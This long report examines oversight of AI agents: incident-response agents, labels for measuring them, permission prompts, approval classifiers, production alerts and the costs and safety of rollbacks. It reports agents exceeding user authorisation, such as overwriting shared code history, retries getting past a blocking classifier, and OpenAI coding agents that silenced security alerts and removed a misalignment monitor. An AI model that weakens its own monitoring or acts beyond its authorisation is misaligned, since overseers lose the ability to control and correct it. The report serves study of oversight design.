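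Google's AI Operator agent responds first when an alert goes off. It tests several possible causes at once, chooses a response, waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't. For critical operations it works at level 2, so an engineer must approve what it does, but it can act alone on minor incidents. If it can't find the cause, it passes the incident to an engineer with a record of its work so far.

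AI Operator can't change a live service directly. It sends each proposed action to a separate control system, which first does a trial run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and checks for other actions under way. If the risk looks unusually high, the control system lowers the request from level 3 to level 2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. Engineers can also halt all the agents' actions at once. A survey, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), recommends a similar division between low-risk actions that a team has practised undoing and high-risk ones such as permanent configuration changes.

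Papapanagiotou and colleagues report good results for tools that only advise people. In an A/B test, giving engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause of an incident cut the average time to mitigate it by 10%. Dashboards that gather the relevant evidence for each incident cut the time by about 44% where they were available, but the researchers don't explain how Google made that comparison, and those incidents may have been easier to diagnose. AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but they report neither its precision nor its recall, so we can't tell how often it would roll back a healthy version.

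### Observed and true precision

To measure how often an agent is right, Google needs labels that give the correct response to each past incident. It grades these labels bronze, silver or gold. Software produces bronze labels using simple rules. Silver labels are also automatic, but Google tests them against gold labels, which human experts have verified. An agent's observed precision is how often its responses match the labels, and its true precision is how often its responses are right.

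Errors in the automatic labels can make an agent's precision look higher or lower than it is. Suppose an agent responds to 100 incidents and is right in 90 of them, and the automatic labels are also right in 90. If the 10 wrong labels all fall on incidents that the agent got right, the agent will match only 80 labels. If they fall on the 10 incidents that it got wrong, it will match all 100. Its observed precision could therefore be anywhere from 80% to 100%, although its true precision is 90%.

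If Google underestimated an agent, it would lose some useful automation, but overestimating one is more dangerous because Google could then let it act alone. A simple labelling rule and an AI agent are quite likely to make the same mistakes. For example, both might blame the last release before the failure, an error that Gandalf's designers worked to avoid. Google reduces the problem by having experts review a varied sample of incidents and using their answers to correct the automatic labels.

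Gold labels can be wrong as well. To save engineers work, Google's software suggests which actions resolved an incident, and the on-call engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. A tired engineer at the end of a long incident may accept it without checking. The label also records what people did, even if it wasn't necessary. If they rolled back a healthy release during a temporary network fault, and the fault then cleared by itself, the incident could be labeled with "rollback" as the correct answer. An agent that learned from such cases would repeat the false rollback and score well for it. AI Operator tests its own actions by checking whether the alert clears afterward, so it could also count a false rollback as a success.

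Google requires an agent to show a sustained, statistically significant success rate on gold labels before it moves up to level 3. Even an agent that made no mistakes would need about 300 verified cases to show with 95% confidence that its precision is above 99%, and about 30 to show that it is above 90%. Google has enough incidents for this, but the retailer has only 17 alarms a year. Even the lower standard would take it about 20 months, and by then it would have replaced its agent more than 150 times.

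AI also makes it harder to choose what to roll back. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect AI coding tools to increase the volume of new code up to fourfold. If engineers have made dozens of changes since the last good version, rolling back to it also removes any bug fixes and security patches among them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend switching off only the faulty part where possible, or having AI write a quick repair. But a quick repair is also a rushed release, and Flagsmith's first fix in January 2026 contained an error that caused its outage.

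## Do people ignore warnings about AI agents?

Google's AI Operator must get an engineer's approval before it carries out a critical operation. Coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer, ask for approval far more often. An agent fixing a bug might edit two files and then need to run a command that deletes old data. In manual mode, the software shows the developer the command and waits for a yes or no. These permission prompts can prevent harm that a developer would not find by reading the finished code, such as a deleted folder or a leaked password.

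A heart monitor sounds an alarm when it detects a possible problem, but software shows a permission prompt for every action of a certain type, whether or not anything seems wrong. In the earlier formula, prompting on every action gives a recall of 100% and a false alarm rate of 100%, so the precision equals the base rate. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 999 of every 1,000 prompts are for safe actions that the user only has to approve.

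### One dangerous command

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tested how well people use permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

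The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier, rather than the user, reviews actions. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Having a person check the classifier's work would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier.

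Testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline looks like alarm fatigue, but it explains few of the misses. If testers had kept their early rate, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and 874 of the 910 misses would still have happened.

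Testers may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work, and some may not have understood what the command would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands but not their effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code the script contains run. Sending fewer prompts wouldn't help a developer who can't tell from the prompt what they are approving.

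People did much better when the actions were familiar and the prompts used plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve or deny every action, and blocked about 60% of those seven.

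Yan's experiment also tested whether fewer prompts would help. For a second group, an AI model approved eight of the harmless actions and prompted people about the remaining ten actions. This raised the share of prompts that concerned actions that went too far from 39% to 70%, yet people blocked only 54% of those actions. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask each time, received about 11 prompts each, and blocked about 40% of the actions that went too far.

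Fewer prompts therefore didn't lead to more blocking. But the study took participants only about 11 minutes, so they had little time to tire of the prompts. Two in five actions were also improper, far more than a developer would normally see. The experiment is better evidence that people can reject an action they understand than that the precision of the prompts doesn't matter.

### Switching off the prompts

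Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts on real projects, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many click without reading. But a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, an attentive developer who rejected only dangerous commands would approve 99.9%.

The 3% that users reject probably include many harmless commands that didn't suit the task. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% said they step in while an agent is working because it has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 34% said they do so because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

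Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic contrasts this with the 3% rejection rate for permission prompts to show that users look harder at plans. Users may do so, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because a plan contains many decisions and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual actions and each plan contains 16 actions. If the objections are independent, the user would object to something in about 39% of plans without reading them any more carefully.

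Users' settings are better evidence that people mute permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. That figure includes anyone who did so even once. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off, which is a better measure of how much work goes unchecked. Turning off the prompts may leave no other check on the agent's actions, whereas monitoring software such as Grafana keeps checking for a problem after an engineer silences the alert.

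Some developers keep the prompts but write exceptions that make them nearly useless. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve certain shell commands automatically. Many of these rules covered any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice allows almost anything. OpenAI saw the same behaviour among staff using its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings let the agent start another copy of Codex with its restrictions turned off.

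Turning off prompts isn't always reckless, since some developers run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage an agent can do. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt their agents more often. They seem to spend less effort approving each step and more watching where the work is going.

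*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for an informed choice. People rarely report sessions in which nothing goes wrong, so these numbers can't show how risky it is to switch off the prompts.

Two independent surveys also found that developers often approve actions without much thought. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the real figures may be worse.

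Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost the same, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents.

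Developers who inspected the exact changes an agent made to their files were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without careful review. The survey can't show that inspecting the changes made developers more careful, but the chemical plant experiments suggest that it could.

### Two stages of review

Auto mode's classifier takes over most of the decisions that developers were approving by habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains how it works:

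1. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead without a check. So do edits to files in the project folder, because developers can review and undo them later.
2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the first stage. There the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the first stage flags an action, the second stage looks at it again and reasons through the case before deciding.
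4. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision to a person.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left these out so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Confident closing messages could similarly sway AI judges of customer-service agents.

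Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to do more than the user had authorised. The classifier's first stage alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5% and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. Adding the second stage cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

The table applies these rates to 100,000 actions, on the assumption that one action in 1,000 is dangerous.

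| Check | Dangerous actions flagged | Safe actions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 100 of 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| First stage only | 93 of 100 | About 8,490 | 1% |
| Both stages | 83 of 100 | About 400 | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through about one in nine of the dangerous actions the first stage caught. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

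Even with both stages, about five blocks in six would be false. An on-call engineer whose alerts were wrong that often might soon start to ignore them. But a blocked agent can read the reason and try something else, so a false block usually leads to one retry. A false rollback, by contrast, withdraws a healthy version from every customer it was serving.

OpenAI built a similar reviewer for Codex, and Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how few of its rejections reach a person. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone in manual mode. The reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected 7. After those rejections, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three.

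As with retried releases, repeated attempts give a dangerous action more chances to get through. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, at least one of three attempts would get through about 43% of the time. The limit of three blocks in a row helps by stopping an agent from trying indefinitely.

A classifier can block actions frequently even if the agent never attempts anything dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as a sign that auto mode was "doing real work". But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Gusto would have to review the blocked actions to know what the classifier prevented.

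### Weighing Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and auto mode makes it more useful by letting the agent work longer without interruption. The company itself ran the comparison that favoured its classifier, and it doesn't list the dangerous commands it used. It also gives no false alarm rate for either side, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the commands. The 0.4% rate comes from the earlier tests in March, on different actions.

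The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. They may have cared more about finishing the task than protecting a test environment. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% could therefore be too low or too high for developers at work.

The decline during a session is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Someone who approves every prompt without reading it will get through more prompts than someone who reads each one, and would have missed the dangerous command at any point in the session.

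Anthropic's evidence from real use has a similar problem. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode, and some choose manual review because the work is risky. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode to check each action by hand when the agent works on production systems. Mistakes there would do the most damage, so manual sessions could look worse even if manual review worked better.

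These weaknesses are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but they make the experiment a poor guide to what a careful person would catch. Anthropic conceded in its March article that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and in its August article it still recommended personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems. By then, though, so few people seemed to review carefully that Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it later became the built-in starting mode on every plan.

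The classifier did worse in an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer system where similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through most of the actions that overstepped the user's permission. Some of these were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier doesn't check. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their result with Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The test still shows that a team can't assume the classifier will catch as many errors in the team's own work as Anthropic reported, especially if the instructions are vague.

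### Alerts on agents in production

A developer who answers a permission prompt has usually just given the agent its task and can still prevent the action. The retailer's engineers get an alert after something seems to have gone wrong in conversations they haven't seen, so they can't rely on findings about permission prompts to predict how people will respond to those alerts.

Salesforce's *Agentforce Studio’s New Health Monitoring Tool Aims to Catch ‘Silent Failures’* describes typical alerts for live agents. The tool measures how often an agent's responses fail, how long customers wait, and how often the agent passes a conversation to a person. It tracks these in five-minute intervals and emails the team when one crosses a limit. It then waits, normally for 30 minutes, before sending another alert, to prevent "notification fatigue".

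A waiting period prevents repeated emails about one lasting fault but is less useful against random false alarms. Suppose the retailer's 20,000 daily conversations arrive evenly, about 69 in each five-minute interval. If the true failure rate is 5%, and an alert goes out whenever an interval's rate exceeds 10%, chance alone will cause about 16 false alarms a day. A 30-minute waiting period would reduce them only to about 12. Measuring over a longer period or raising the 10% limit would help much more.

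No published study seems to have measured how often teams mute or ignore alerts about live AI agents. Salesforce gives no figures either. The experience of hospitals and on-call engineers suggests that teams are likely to mute noisy alerts, but nobody can yet say how common this is or whether it has caused teams to miss serious failures.

Some companies try to avoid this problem by having software investigate warnings first. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring for agents inside the company. Probes first look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. A reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation follow before a person responds.

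*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a theoretical model of a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending the reviewer more actions can make the whole system less safe. Anthropic's numbers give a rough idea of how this could happen. If a filter passes on only the riskiest actions, which include 70% of the dangerous ones, a reviewer who stays fresh and catches 17% of those will stop about 12% of all dangerous actions. If the reviewer instead receives every action and tires, they might stop only 5%. Both rates are low, so the reviewer also needs prompts that are easier to judge.

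### Agents, patients and servers

Doctors and nurses agree that a patient with no heartbeat needs help, but people often disagree about whether an agent has done anything wrong. In Yan's experiment, the assistant phoned the airport to confirm a flight without being asked. Yan counted this as going too far, yet 88% of the people who reviewed every action approved it. They may have been careless or thought the call was helpful.

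Most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined involved this kind of disagreement: the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a proposed set of code changes, and the agent could take this as permission to overwrite the shared copy of the code and its history, which the user never mentioned. A team can't measure false alarms until it decides what the agent may do. The retailer might set a limit on the refunds its agent can pay without approval, then count an alarm as false if the agent stayed within that limit.

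It can also take much longer to find out whether an alarm was right. A nurse at the bedside can often tell within a minute, and a failed request to a server usually returns an error at once. The retailer might not discover an improper refund until it checks its accounts at the end of the month, about eight releases later. Anthropic had only 52 overeager actions to test because its agent had to attempt each one in a real session and someone had to notice and label it.

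Users' approvals provide labels much sooner, but like Google's labels for past incidents, they may reflect people's mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer accepted 99.1% of requests in a test that compared its decisions with past user approvals.

Agents have an advantage over patients and servers because another model can review an action before it happens and the agent can respond to the decision. For example, a reviewer can tell an agent not to delete shared files, and the agent may then find another way to finish the job. A language model already did the first review of alerts in the cloud system that Yu and colleagues studied. It was right 98% of the time about whether engineers needed to act, but it could only filter the alerts.

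Agents can also interfere with their own monitoring, which patients and servers don't ordinarily do. *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two incidents at OpenAI in which coding agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring. An engineer who sees no alerts therefore needs to know that the monitor is still running, and the agent shouldn't have permission to change it.

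## What does a needless rollback cost?

When Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocks a command, the agent usually only has to retry once. A false rollback can interrupt customers, keep an improvement or a security fix out of service, take up engineers' time and make them less willing to believe the next alarm. Sometimes the rollback itself breaks something. Engineers have described examples of most of these effects, but they rarely give figures.

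### Customers in the middle of something

Web requests usually finish in under a second, so few are in progress when a rollback happens. But according to Restate's *Dealing with versioning in long running agents*, an agent waiting for someone's approval or doing extensive research can run for weeks, so some tasks will inevitably still be running when the version changes. Several toolkits for building agents can pause a task and resume it later from a record of the steps so far. If the version has changed in the meantime, the record may not be compatible with the version that resumes the task.

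Suppose the retailer's conversations last 10 minutes, and 2% of them end with a refund that a manager has to approve the next day. If 1,000 canary conversations are spread evenly over the day, about seven are open when the trigger fires. About 20 refunds are also waiting for approval, and the old version has to finish them. If the rollback came a week later, with the new version handling all 20,000 conversations, about 140 conversations would be open and about 400 refunds would be waiting.

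The retailer could send new conversations to the old version and let open ones finish on the version they started with. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* reports that Anthropic avoids updating all its running agents at once, also to prevent disruption. But if the new version really is bad, this gives it longer to do harm. A sensible compromise would be to let questions about delivery dates finish and pass the open refunds to a person.

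People can also come to depend on a particular version of a model. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed an older model, GPT-4o, for most users. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI gave no transition period and that existing conversations with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5. Users complained of broken workflows, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* describes some who said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitting that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for their work "was a mistake".

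In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o. About 13% described practical dependence on the model, such as a creative business built around it, and about 27% described an emotional attachment. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the hashtag began as a protest, so these shares don't apply to ChatGPT's users in general. Notice of the change was a common enough subject that *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of about 57,000 posts, has a separate category for how the transition was handled.

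OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users had needed more time to move important uses to another model. In February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT with two weeks' notice. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, business and education customers can now keep using some older models for a limited time while they adapt.

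This was a planned upgrade, with no alarm or rollback, so it is evidence only that a sudden change of version can disrupt people. Few customers will grieve for a refund agent, and they will hardly have had time to get used to a version that the retailer withdraws after one day. The case is more relevant to a rollback after several weeks, when business customers may have written software that relies on the new version's answers.

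### Improvements and fixes that arrive late

Suppose a new version fails in 4% of conversations and the old one in 5%, but the AI judge misreads the new version's writing style and the trigger rolls it back. If engineers take three days to find the mistake, the old version handles 60,000 conversations in that time, and about 600 more of them fail than would have with the new version. At $10 per failure in staff time and lost sales, the delay costs $6,000.

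If the withdrawn version had been only as good as the old one, customers would have lost nothing from the delay. False rollbacks therefore do the most harm when they remove the best versions. Those versions may also be the most likely to be rolled back by mistake, because the judge is more likely to make mistakes after a large change in how the agent works.

The loss is much greater if nobody finds the mistake. Engineers who believe the alarm may abandon the change, which takes very little of their time. The retailer then has 200 avoidable failed conversations a day, which cost it $730,000 over a year. Retesting each withdrawn version for a few hours would cost far less.

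Other releases have to wait too. KL and colleagues report that every false positive at Meta paused or rolled back a deployment, which lengthened the queue behind it and left more of the company's machines partly updated. They consider false positives the main operational burden of health checks. The retailer releases a version about every three and a half days, so a three-day investigation would last almost until the next release. If its engineers then combined two sets of changes in one release to catch up, they would find it harder to trace a fault to its cause.

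Security fixes are the most worrying to delay, and the cost of delaying them is the hardest to estimate. Flagsmith's blocked fix is a similar case, though it wasn't for a security flaw. For example, customers might discover a phrase that makes the retailer's agent approve refunds they aren't entitled to, and a new version might fix the flaw. If five people a day use the phrase to get $100 each, a three-day delay costs $1,500. If the phrase spreads online and 500 people a day use it, the same delay costs $150,000. When an alarm automatically rolls back a version with a security fix, an engineer should therefore check the alarm at once, even at night.

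### Engineers' time

The service's owner, not an automatic trigger, decided on the false rollback that TikTok's engineers describe in *Backstitch*. The measuring tool that distorted the response times had arrived through another piece of software that the service used, so it was easy to overlook as the cause. Engineers confirmed the explanation after a later change removed the tool and test environments with no customers stopped reporting response times.

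They don't report how long this took, but they do give a time for a related job, repairing a fault in the records that connect one request's steps across many services. In 20 cases, the median repair by hand took 90 minutes, not counting review and release. If investigating a false rollback took as long, 24 a year would take 36 hours, less than one engineer's working week.

By this rough estimate, investigation is one of the smaller costs, unless each rollback involves several people or wakes someone up. KL and colleagues are more concerned about its effect on the engineers who do it. False alarms leave on-call engineers with less capacity for real incidents, and they resent on-call work that teaches them nothing.

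### How going back can break things

*You Can't Have a Rollback Button* points out that a rollback restores a web application's code but not everything the code interacts with, such as databases and cached pages.

The most common obstacle to rolling back at Amazon, according to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, is a change in how programs store data or communicate. For example, if a new version starts compressing the files it saves, the old version can't read those files after a rollback because it doesn't decompress them.

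Even changing one number can cause trouble. In another of Amazon's examples, two servers signal each other every five seconds to show they are still running, and each closes the connection if a signal is late. A new version signals every ten seconds. While both versions are running, during a deployment or a rollback, old servers keep disconnecting from new ones that are working properly.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues studied 123 upgrade failures in eight widely used systems for storing and processing data (*Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, 2021). About two-thirds happened because two versions of the software were incompatible. Of these, 60% involved stored data and 40% involved messages between machines. A rollback creates the same danger as an upgrade, because one version has to read what another has written. The study can't show how often rollbacks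 work, since users who solved a problem by rolling back may never have reported it.

Some releases can't be undone. In 2021, users of the database CockroachDB could normally switch between small updates in either direction, but version 21.1.8 accidentally included a change that, under the default settings, prevented them from returning to an earlier version. Cockroach Labs removed the release from its website, according to its *Technical Advisory 69874* (2021). More recently, *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) tested upgrades of storage systems and found six incompatibilities that crashed a whole cluster of machines and four that lost or corrupted data.

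A false rollback could cause the same problems in an agent that was working correctly. Suppose the retailer's new version can refund part of an order and records this in a new field. After the rollback, the old version checks only the original field, finds no refund, and pays the customer the full amount. Or suppose the payments system switched from dollars to cents when the new version went live. If engineers restore only the old prompt, the agent will enter 20 for a $20 refund, and the customer will get 20 cents.

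*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested rollback in AI agents that act through physical devices by disturbing them after an upgrade, for example with sensor noise or delayed movements. Rollback succeeded in 79.6% of attempts, and afterwards the agents recovered only part of their earlier success at their tasks. The figure doesn't carry over to the retailer, whose customer-service agent has no sensors, but it is a reason to measure how often rollbacks work.

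The release system can fail too. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) describes a case in which the program that measures a canary's success crashes partway through because some records no longer include the time zone. The release system records the deployment as failed but leaves the new version running. An engineer who looks only at the log will think customers are back on the old version.

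Other systems do the opposite when measurements are missing. AWS's *Monitoring deployments for automatic rollback* describes a service for changing a program's settings that undoes a change if an alarm goes off or has too little data. This is cautious, but a night with little traffic or a broken measuring tool could cause a false rollback. The retailer's agent for business customers would be especially prone to false rollbacks because it has only 200 conversations a day.

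### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital missed emailed warnings about its faulty release, then made the failure worse by removing new code, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had written code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. To mark orders for the new programme, Knight reused a yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then copied the new code to seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers and missed the last one.

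When trading began, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on an old function called Power Peg. Power Peg had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counting elsewhere without retesting Power Peg, so it now kept sending orders even after an order was complete.

While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so incoming flagged orders now activated it there too. The SEC found that this "worsened the problem" but didn't estimate how much of the firm's loss came from the removal.

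Knight's rollback was the wrong remedy for a real fault, not a false rollback. Staff were right to act, because the release had failed on one server and was losing Knight a great deal of money. But they restored the old code while incoming orders still used the flag with its new meaning. Knight would also have had to stop accepting flagged orders to roll back safely.

The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whichever version was at fault. The retailer could give its engineers a similar switch that stops the agent from paying refunds. If they don't know the cause of a problem, the switch is safer than a rollback. If the alarm is false, using the switch only delays some refunds.

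### Making rollbacks safe

Amazon's main technique is to split a risky change into two releases. In AWS's example, engineers want to switch a service's stored data from XML to JSON.

1. In the first release, called Prepare, every server learns to read JSON but goes on writing XML.
2. Engineers confirm that every server has the update, then wait, usually for a few days, in case they need to undo it.
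3. In the second release, called Activate, the servers start writing JSON. If engineers undo this release, the servers return to the Prepare version, which can read both formats.

Engineers can undo whichever release is the latest, but they can't undo both once the servers have written JSON, because the version from before Prepare can't read it. The software also has to be able to read XML until engineers have converted all the old data. The retailer could introduce partial refunds in the same way, by first releasing a version that can read the new field and later one that writes to it.

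This technique can conflict with automatic rollback. AWS recommends being able to restore an AI agent's known-good version within five minutes. If that version predates the Prepare release, an automatic system will restore an agent that can't read the current data. Before the team activates a new format, it should set the rollback target to the Prepare release or a later version.

AWS also recommends testing rollback before each release. Engineers update about half the servers in a test environment, then the rest, then roll them all back in the same stages, with realistic traffic throughout. Amazon once missed a fault because each service in its test environment had only one server, so the old and new versions never ran side by side.

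Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such tests can be simple. Engineers could have exposed more than 80% of the failures by running two consecutive versions, and more than 70% with workloads that the systems' developers already had in their tests. The retailer could usefully simulate a customer whose refund the new version starts and the old version has to finish.

### A year of false rollbacks

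KL and colleagues don't give the monetary cost of Meta's false positives, *Backstitch* doesn't give the cost of TikTok's rollback, and the survey of enterprises that had rolled back AI agents doesn't give the cost of the false rollbacks. The following account is therefore invented. It describes a company that is larger than the retailer and has several agents.

In one year, the company's triggers fire 36 times. Twenty-four of these alarms are false, and each causes a rollback that costs $20,000 in delayed improvements, interruptions to customers and engineers' time. The other 12 are for real failures. If engineers override one of these and release the bad version, the company loses $180,000. They override 5% of the real alarms at first, but 30% after many false ones.

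| | Overrides at 5% | Overrides at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 24 false rollbacks | $480,000 | $480,000 |
| Real failures that engineers override | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Cost of those failures | $108,000 | $648,000 |
| Total | $588,000 | $1,128,000 |

The false rollbacks cost $480,000 directly. They also cost $540,000 indirectly, because engineers have lost trust and now let through three more real failures a year. A company that counted only the direct cost would miss more than half of the total cost.

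This result depends heavily on how much overrides rise. If engineers overrode only 10% of correct stops, lost trust would add $108,000, much less than the direct cost. The two costs are equal when overrides reach about 27%. Engineers at Google and Microsoft have overridden correct stops, but neither company has reported how often, so 30% is a guess. Distrustful engineers would also override more false alarms. If they overrode 30% of those too, instead of 5%, they would put six more healthy versions back into service and save up to $120,000, leaving a net loss from distrust of at least $420,000.

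The average of $20,000 may also be misleading. If 23 of the rollbacks cost $5,000 each and the other cost $365,000 because the old version paid refunds twice, the total would still be $480,000. In that case, the company should spend money on rehearsing rollbacks before it tries to make the triggers more precise.

Even with overrides at 30%, the triggers stop 8.4 real failures a year that would otherwise cost about $1.5 million. That is about three times the direct cost of the false rollbacks, so switching the triggers off would be a mistake. If the company halved its false rollbacks and overrides returned to 5%, it would save $780,000 a year.

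## How sure should a trigger be before it rolls an agent back?

When a trigger fires, it's more likely that the new version is bad, but not certain. How likely it has to be before rolling the agent back depends on how much harm it would do to roll back a good version compared with keeping a bad one.

Let p be the probability that the version is bad, C the cost of a false rollback, and L the loss that a team avoids by withdrawing a bad version now. A team that rolls back pays C if the version was healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. A team that does nothing loses L if the version was bad, so its expected cost is pL. Rolling back is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

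p > C / (C + L)

Pauker and Kassirer derived the same rule for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited* that doctors haven't used it widely because its thresholds seem implausibly far from the ones they apply in practice. A gap like this can reveal how people are implicitly weighing the two kinds of error. For example, an engineer who wants to be at least half sure before rolling back is acting as if a false rollback did as much harm as a missed failure.

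For the larger company whose triggers fired 36 times in a year, a false rollback cost $20,000 and a bad version left in service cost $180,000. The threshold is therefore 20,000 / (20,000 + 180,000), or 10%. But the 24 false rollbacks also cost the company $540,000 in lost trust, or $22,500 each. Including this raises C, the cost of a false rollback, to $42,500 and the threshold to about 19%.

Twelve of the 36 alarms were right, a precision of 33%, so rolling back every time was better than ignoring the alarms. But some alarms may be much less reliable than that average. Suppose 18 of them only just crossed their limits, and 2 of those were right. Their precision would be 11%, which would justify a rollback if the company counts only the direct cost, but not if it also counts lost trust. KL and colleagues write that Meta is changing its health checks to report how far a measurement crossed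 its limit and on how many machines, so that release systems can respond to a narrow failure differently from a large one.

### Harm that can't be undone

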